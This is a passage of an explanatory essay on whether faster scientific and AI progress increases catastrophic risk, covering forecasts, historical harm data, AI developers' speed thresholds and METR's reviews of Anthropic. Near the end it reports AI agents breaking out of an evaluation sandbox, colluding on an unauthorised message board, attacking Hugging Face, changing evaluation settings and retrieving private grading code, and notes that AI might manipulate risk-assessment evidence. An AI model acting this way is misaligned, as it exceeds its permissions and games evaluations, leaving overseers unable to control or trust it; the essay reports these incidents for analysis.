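Science may respond to the danger quickly enough to shorten the period of risk. American funding for research on infectious disease rose sharply during the AIDS epidemic and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned Covid-19. The forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic will fall after 2050, by about 70% according to the experts. But much of this evidence concerns reactions to diseases that humanity survived. Clancy expects a survivable engineered pandemic to be much more likely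 than one that causes extinction, so a survivable one would probably come first and serve as a warning, though this isn't guaranteed.

He gives even odds that faster science could reduce extinction risk in this way. Multiplying the three probabilities leaves about a 6% chance that the danger is high, that science can still bring it forward, and that faster science can't shorten it:

$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.06$$

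Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance could still decide the matter if the future is valuable enough, but he is reluctant to calculate the balance because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. By his own odds, if the danger is high and science can still affect when it begins, faster science is as likely to reduce extinction risk as to increase it. He therefore recommends generally pursuing faster science and protection against its dangers as separate goals, except for unusually risky work such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

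The case for trusting the superforecasters has weakened since Clancy wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. That error matters for biology because Clancy expects AI to reduce the expertise an attacker needs. If the two groups are equally likely to be right about extinction, his 6% becomes 12.5%, and the chance that faster science reduces a high risk also doubles.

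## Whether harm has followed the pace of progress

Clancy's estimates concern a danger that has not arrived yet. Researchers can check whether the harm from older technologies grew as they advanced, but only for ordinary harm, such as deaths in battle or break-ins by hackers, because no existential catastrophe has happened.

| Field | Measure of capability | Measure of harm | Harm as capability grew |
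|---|---|---|---|
| War over the centuries | Power of weapons | Killings relative to population | Fell, on disputed figures |
| Battles since 1600 | Lethality of weapons | Share of troops lost per day | Fell |
| Nuclear weapons | Number of warheads | Nuclear wars | None at any number |
| Software | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Rose, but usually more slowly |
| Biology | Access to AI models | Novices who complete laboratory work | No significant difference |

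Most of these comparisons test whether harm rises with the level of technology, but the premise is that danger per year rises with the rate of progress. The most useful cases are therefore those in which progress suddenly sped up.

### Weapons and restraint

The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan argued that a society is stable when its restraint keeps up with its power. Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, expresses this as:

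$$S = \frac{f_1(R)}{f_2(T)}$$

Here $S$ is a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making, $R$ is the quality of the morals, laws and habits that restrain its members, and $T$ is its technological power. His most extreme example is a hunting tribe that obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. By his account, the hunters wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. He thinks the same failure takes much longer, sometimes centuries, when people develop a technology themselves. For example, he argues that iron weapons, which were cheap enough to arm every man, made war dangerously bloody until new moral and political ideas spread in the first millennium BC.

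On this view, fast progress is dangerous only if restraint falls behind; otherwise, violence can decline while weapons improve. Nazaretyan tests this by dividing the number of people killed in a century by the sum of the world's population at its beginning, middle and end, which roughly counts everyone who lived in it. He puts war deaths at 100 to 120 million out of 10.1 billion people in the twentieth century, or about 1%, and 35 million out of 3 billion in the nineteenth, or 1.2%. The share killed in war hardly changed, although he estimates that weapons became a million times more powerful in the hundred years before the mid-twentieth century.

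His later paper, *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017), puts violent deaths, including murders, at about 500,000 a year between 2000 and 2010. That is roughly 7 per 100,000 people, which he considers a record low. He says the situation has worsened since 2011.

These figures are uncertain. In a note to the 2017 paper, Nazaretyan cites Chinese historians who estimate that 60 to 100 million people died in the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion. If they are right, those conflicts alone killed 2% to 3.3% of the population he uses for the nineteenth century, and the trend in war deaths is a steep fall rather than nearly flat. His total for all twentieth-century violence, 4% to 5% of the population, also doesn't fit his other numbers. He writes that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers, which would make the total only 3%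 to 3.6%. He acknowledges that the data are contradictory and that scholars don't calculate them in a common way. A single quiet decade is also a poor comparison for a century, because the two world wars together lasted only about ten years.

More fundamentally, nobody has measured $R$. Nazaretyan says that the two functions and the methods for estimating their inputs are still under consideration. If historians infer strong restraint from a society's survival and weak restraint from its collapse, the hypothesis will fit every case. To test it, they would have to rate a society's restraint without knowing whether it survived. Nazaretyan does list psychological warning signs, such as a feeling of omnipotence and a desire for "small victorious wars", but he identifies them mostly in societies whose crises he already knows about.

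### Deadlier weapons, fewer daily casualties

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy had better data, because armies count their losses. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report by his Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, identified 18 major advances in lethality, from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. Dupuy scored weapons by how many people they could theoretically kill in an hour, using factors such as range, accuracy and rate of fire. He then compared the scores with the share of an army killed or wounded per day of battle. According to The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, that share has declined since 1600, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century.

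The main reason is that soldiers spread out. Dupuy calculated that modern weapons, excluding nuclear ones, are about 2,000 times as lethal as those of antiquity, and that an army of the same size occupies about 4,000 times as much ground. If casualties rise in proportion to lethality and fall in proportion to the space per soldier, the two changes together would halve casualties. Soldiers also fight from further away and make more use of cover. Lawrence, in *Dispersion versus Lethality*, concludes that such changes in deployment and defence have outweighed the improvements in weapons.

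Daily casualties can fall without wars becoming less deadly, because battles can also get longer. Battles in the seventeenth century were short, but in the twentieth they could last for months. An army that loses 2% of its remaining soldiers every day for a month loses 45% in total, more than an army that loses 20% in a one-day battle. The daily rate also leaves out civilians. Dupuy's comparison is therefore good evidence that people can adapt to a more dangerous technology, but weak evidence that the technology does less harm overall.

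Rifles, machine guns, quick-firing artillery and high-explosive shells made close lines of infantry obsolete in the decades after Napoleon. The 1964 report found that armies typically took 15 to 20 years to adopt a weapon after its invention, and that they did not fully adapt their tactics to these weapons until 1918. Dupuy blamed many of history's bloodiest and least decisive battles on such mismatches between weapons and tactics. This is the best support in the military record for the idea that rapid change is dangerous. But the report counts a drop in the user's casualties as one sign that an army has mastered a new weapon, so the finding that mastery reduces casualties is partly true by definition.

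### Shrinking nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons are an exception to Dupuy's pattern. He thought they were the only weapons to have changed the balance of power without new tactics, and noted that war had yet to test their full effects. They are also an exception to the idea that dangerous technologies always accumulate as knowledge advances. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the number of warheads fell by 83%, from a peak in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Computing and biotechnology advanced rapidly over the same four decades. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

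The decline shows that governments can reduce a dangerous stockpile without slowing technology in general. But the total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The number available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen every year, to 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will soon grow too, because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

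The historical record can't show whether having fewer warheads made nuclear war less likely, because no nuclear war has happened since 1945. Suppose the chance of one was 2% a year for the 45 years to 1990 and 0.5% a year for the 36 years since. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period would then be 34%. If the annual chance instead rose from 0.5% to 2% in 1990, the chance of avoiding it would be 39%. A record without nuclear war is about equally likely in both cases, so it can't show whether the danger has fallen to a quarter or quadrupled.

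### Software flaws in 2026

Software is a better test of speed, because AI greatly accelerated the discovery of flaws within a single year. Companies and researchers list publicly disclosed flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI.

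The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. At that rate, the number exploited roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400, as the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222. If the average exploited flaw did as much damage as before, the harm would have doubled too.

The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published flaws has fallen since 2025, however. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identifies 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If half of 2025's flaws were published in the first half of that year, the 1.9% would be about 460 flaws. The number of exploited flaws would then have risen by only about 8%, while the number of published flaws rose by almost half.

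Exploitation may have accelerated since then. If VulnCheck calculated its November share in the same way, the number of exploited flaws rose from 495 at the end of June to about 1,400 by mid-November, and the monthly rate rose from roughly 80 to 200.

Other counts also show an increase in exploitation. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that disclosed flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. According to Greig's *Google* (2026), Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The counts differ because each organisation has its own sources and standards of evidence. In all of them, exploitation rose as discovery sped up, but in the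 two that allow a direct comparison, exploitation grew much less than discovery.

One reason is that the number of disclosed flaws partly reflects defensive work, since companies can fix flaws already in their software once they are found. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of them. Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, so some of the acceleration may come from a one-time backlog of old flaws.

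Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, who can study the fix to learn what it repairs. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. An organisation that takes 100 days to install updates would once have been protected before the typical first attack on such a flaw, but would now still be exposed. This fits the view that danger depends on how quickly protection follows.

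These counts don't measure the damage. Attackers can use one flaw against ten computers or ten million, and some attacks go unnoticed. Flaws disclosed in November have also had little time to attract attackers, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so researchers have tested an earlier step, whether better AI makes inexperienced people more capable in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind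 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but the people using AI had no clear advantage in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

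But the trial doesn't rule out a considerable benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For the main measure, the plausible effects range from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

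Other results suggested that AI helped. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. They also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

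The trial used models that are now old, mostly systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in August 2025, partway through. On software tasks, the leading models of late 2026 have time horizons about 17 times as long as GPT-5's. They aren't necessarily 17 times as useful in a laboratory, but the trial's result doesn't show how useful they are there.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But people with some training might have been better at spotting the models' mistakes, and so might have gained more from using the models.

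### Forecasters who got AI right

The 2022 forecasting tournament offers an indirect test. If rapid AI progress is a sign of danger, the people who best predicted that progress might deserve more weight for their views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' estimates of existential risk with their accuracy on questions that had since resolved. It found that those who had judged AI progress better were not systematically more or less worried.

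As a group, though, the more worried specialists underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did. For example, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the specialists more about the pace of AI. If this forecast were the only evidence, the ratio would be nearly four to one.

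A forecaster who is right about the pace of progress may still be wrong about the danger. One person may expect AI to improve quickly and remain under control, while another expects slower progress that ends in disaster. If two forecasters predict the same events up to 2025 and disagree only about 2100, nothing that happens by 2025 can show which of them is right. The lack of a relation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on extinction is therefore weak evidence against the premise that speed brings danger. It mainly shows that short-term results can't yet settle the disagreement.

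### From ordinary harm to extinction

In *Preparing for the 21st Century Existential Risks*, LePoire proposes estimating existential risk by extrapolating from smaller events, as researchers do with earthquakes. But extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors. Suppose that a war killing at least a million people begins every 25 years on average. If wars ten times as deadly are a third as frequent, a war that kills everyone would come about once in 1,900 years. If they are a fifth as frequent, it would come about once in 14,000 years. A century would contain only about four wars that kill at least a million people, too few to tell whether the ratio is a third or a fifth. The pattern might also not hold all the way to extinction, because killing the last survivors in remote places could be much harder than killing the first billion people.

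Rare events can also account for most of the total harm without appearing in the historical record. At the rate Nazaretyan gives for 2000 to 2010, ordinary violence would take 2,000 years to kill a billion people. A nuclear war might do so in a few months. Violence could therefore fall in almost every decade while the expected number of deaths rose.

Survival also distorts the record. In Nazaretyan's account, only societies that controlled their tools survived. If 100 societies acquired a new weapon and 20 destroyed themselves without leaving records, a historian studying the other 80 would find that restraint had always kept up with technology, although it had failed in a fifth of cases. The process also depended on having many separate societies, so that others could carry on when one collapsed. A closely connected world lacks that safeguard. Nazaretyan extends his theory to natural selection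 among civilisations on different planets, but this would not help the inhabitants of a planet whose civilisation failed.

The relation between capability and harm may also change once a technology passes a certain level. Cities can't spread out to escape hydrogen bombs the way soldiers could to escape artillery. The number of security flaws that attackers exploit may depend partly on how many skilled people they have. That limit would matter less if AI agents could carry out whole attacks alone, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

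Such a change can go unnoticed for a long time when a project has many steps. If making a pathogen takes five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 3%. Raising the chance per step to 60% brings the total to only 8%, a difference that a trial of 153 people would probably not detect. At 90% per step, the total is 59%.

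## The pace of AI progress as a trigger in developers' safety policies

The largest AI developers publish policies that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions each would require. Most are abilities that people could misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but the lists also include speeding up AI research, whether or not anyone misuses it. Under these policies, a faster rate of progress can be a reason to take precautions, so they are a practical test of speed as a warning sign.

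### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

Faster research leaves less time to test each model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of a new generation of models taking four weeks, a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024. A generation at the 2024 pace would therefore have taken about 20 weeks. If a thorough safety review takes six weeks, it would have ended 14 weeks before the next generation was ready at the 2024 pace, but would end two weeks after it at the faster pace, which is an example of the pacing problem within a single company.

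AI research also feeds back on itself, because a model that is good at it can help build a better successor, which can then do the same, whereas a better DNA sequencer doesn't design the next one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats it lists "develop very quickly".

People may also lose track of what is happening. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an investor filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its AI model Claude speeds up the work. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. The assessments would then be least reliable when people most needed them.

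### How fast is too fast

Anthropic has changed its speed threshold twice in 2026. In February, the threshold described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either researchers' productivity or improvement in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant overall capabilities. A version that took effect in July dropped the reference to 2018–2024, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

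Under the July version, a doubling means as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, they would make two ninefold gains in one year, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

The old pace is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If heavy hiring had once pushed progress to 1.5 times its usual rate for that long, the threshold would rise from twice the usual rate to three times. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

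Anthropic added in July that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, a scarcity of new ideas might halve the pace of progress while AI doubled it, leaving the pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. Excluding such cases makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but people would still depend heavily on AI systems they might not be able to check. A separate threshold in the policy covers that danger.

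OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical". AI reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it fully automates AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At five times the pace, the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example would compound to about 59,000-fold in a year.

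These levels come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company planned to revise its rules. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates because developers have used AI to speed it up. It doesn't give a number.

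| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Twice the old pace | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | "Substantially" above historical rates |
| Automation | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | A superhuman AI researcher | Models could replace any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |
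| Main response | Security projects, logging and monitoring of AI development, outside review | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Tighter security and safety reviews |

Anthropic's threshold is much easier to reach than OpenAI's Critical level, but reaching it has milder consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. The company still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with similar models can make a strong case for safety. OpenAI's response is stricter, but a company working at four times the 2024 pace would not meet the Critical level's speed criterion.

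### Code, research and judgement

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI speeds up its work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The share of code written by AI is by itself a weak measure of speed, because engineers could spend all the time they save on checking the results.

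The share of research that Claude leads more closely matches what the thresholds cover. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. But the 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if they overrated AI's contribution.

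Good research also depends on choosing the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments in every case, so differences in coding ability could not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

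This evidence matters because Anthropic had said in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. Eight tasks are too few to show that models have better judgement across all of AI research, and choosing a whole research programme may be harder than choosing the next experiment. But it is no longer safe to assume that human judgement will limit how far AI can speed up research.

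### Eight times the code

In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa estimated what Anthropic's code counts imply about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. The company's contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. If they previously spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

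$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. Eight times the code yields much less than eight times the research because they also have to think, plan and interpret results.

The formula assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work to a particular degree. Kwa tried a wide range of values for this, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 because two effects nearly cancel. If code can't replace other work, researchers will write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them far more time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, a smaller gain in coding speed is enough, because researchers will choose to spend more time coding.

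Some of the extra code may be worth little. AI may help most with code that matters least, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Allowing for a factor of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also build tools they hardly need because building them has become easy or fun. A commenter on Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

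Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Help with other work would raise that figure. Staff estimates are higher, with a median of 4 in an Anthropic survey in March, but METR has found such estimates unreliable. In its early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

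Kwa's method works much less well for the newer figure of 45 times as much code. The basic formula gives an uplift of 6.7, but the same range of assumptions gives anything from 3.7 to 12. The lowest value requires coding to be about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The two code counts also use different baselines and possibly different definitions, so the apparent jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter may be misleading. As code becomes easier to produce, the amount written becomes a less useful measure of the pace of research.

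### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a true measure of researcher uplift would not be a measure of progress, because researchers also need computing to run experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

$$R = U^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $R$ is the speed of research relative to the old pace, and $C$ is the factor by which computing for experiments has increased. With no extra computing, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding computing. If the 2.3-fold efficiency gain in *TasteVal* applied to all of Anthropic's research, it would multiply the speed by about 1.5.

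Doubling the speed of research would not double overall progress, because a model's capability also depends on the computing used to train it. In Anthropic's example, twice the usual progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If training computing still only triples, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain. Methods usually improve threefold a year, so this would be three years of improvement in one, and research on methods would have to go three times as fast. That would require an uplift of about 7 under Greenblatt's formula, assuming no extra computing for experiments.

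Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly calculates an uplift of about 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. On this account, automation is already very advanced by the time overall progress has doubled.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing. If computing for experiments grows as much as uplift does, an uplift of 3 is enough to triple the speed of research. After counting the added computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. But AI may have made the extra computing worth buying, so the two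 causes are hard to separate. Tadepalli's analysis supports rules that limit computing for research. Outsiders could probably check the amount of computing more easily than researcher uplift.

Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Von Foerster's population curve is a reason to be cautious about such extrapolations, since it also described real feedback, which stopped when conditions changed. AI research might similarly run short of computing power or easy discoveries. But waiting for proof that the feedback will continue could use up most of the time available to prepare.

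### METR's checks on Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model, but the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

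METR still accepted the conclusion, because evidence since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in the key fields. So Anthropic was probably right, but much of the evidence came after the model was in use. METR recommended better surveys and more early-warning measures.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the measures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated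 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR reviewed the August report as part of a wider investigation of the acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The threshold of 2 is well inside both ranges, so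 it is unclear from these scores whether Anthropic has crossed it.

Data from all developers gave an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR suggested that earlier scores might understate what Anthropic's older models could do, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who followed only public models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

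METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which implies that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI's share were 50%, it would have been 1.45 times as fast. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so either share could meet the requirement.

### Late, vague and self-assessed

In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened, according to Zinner. Requiring the faster pace to be sustained lengthens the delay. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that it was working at five times the 2024 pace, it would meanwhile make as much progress as it made in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

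OpenAI therefore also watches for a superhuman AI researcher, which should appear before its effects show up in later models. Anthropic allows itself to act on forecasts. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast is sensible when a warning has to come early. But Anthropic did not say how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

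The thresholds also leave important terms undefined. OpenAI illustrates a generation of progress by the step from its model o1 to o3, but it is unclear what would count as an equal step among later models. "Substantially" in Google DeepMind's threshold could mean 20% faster or five times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is the most precise, but the company writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", and defined it three times in under five months. Anthropic defends some flexibility by saying that it can't specify useful tests far in advance. This is plausible given how quickly models outgrow tests, but the flexibility leaves more to the company's judgement.

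That judgement is hard to trust completely, because a developer faces extra work and restrictions if it finds that it has crossed a threshold. METR's reviews are a partial safeguard. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, and it could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. But METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used that right to withhold evidence that could help competitors. Self-assessment isn't always lenient, since in November Anthropic decided, without waiting for conclusive evidence, that it had met the threshold. Its August statement, however, had given the public too little sense of how close it was.

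A related difficulty is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Counts of code written are especially vulnerable, because an engineer whose manager wants higher figures can ask Claude for longer programs. A developer could also slow the rise of a capabilities index by not preparing its models for the tests, even if their abilities were growing just as fast.

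Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate the pace of progress, since it may want investors to see rapid progress and regulators to see a manageable pace. Its policy doesn't tie the threshold to any one figure, which helps because several measures are harder to distort consistently than one. But this also means outsiders can't recalculate the decision. Publishing more of the underlying data would help, but Anthropic fears that the data would also speed up its competitors.

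### What has made developers slow down

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, and the clearest reasons were failures of control rather than measurements of how fast AI was progressing. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

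A month later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has since run without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

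These incidents were better triggers than a speed threshold in one respect, because a company can recognise a break-in immediately, whereas a change in the rate of progress takes months of data to confirm. But an incident gives warning only if people survive and notice it. The speed of progress may also have helped cause these incidents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began, so monitoring had not kept up with what the company was training. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

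Anthropic's recent decisions are more closely connected to speed. On 30 November, less than three weeks after announcing that it had met its threshold, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic's policy did not require a pause when the threshold was met, but the company's stated reason for pausing was essentially its reason for having the threshold.

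The company's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic had already planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

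A pause in general release delays access to new abilities for customers and for anyone who would misuse the models. It does not by itself slow the research that Anthropic's unreleased models help with, which is where the feedback takes place. A pause could also make the speed of progress harder to judge from outside, because charts of public models will flatten even if the company keeps improving its unreleased ones.
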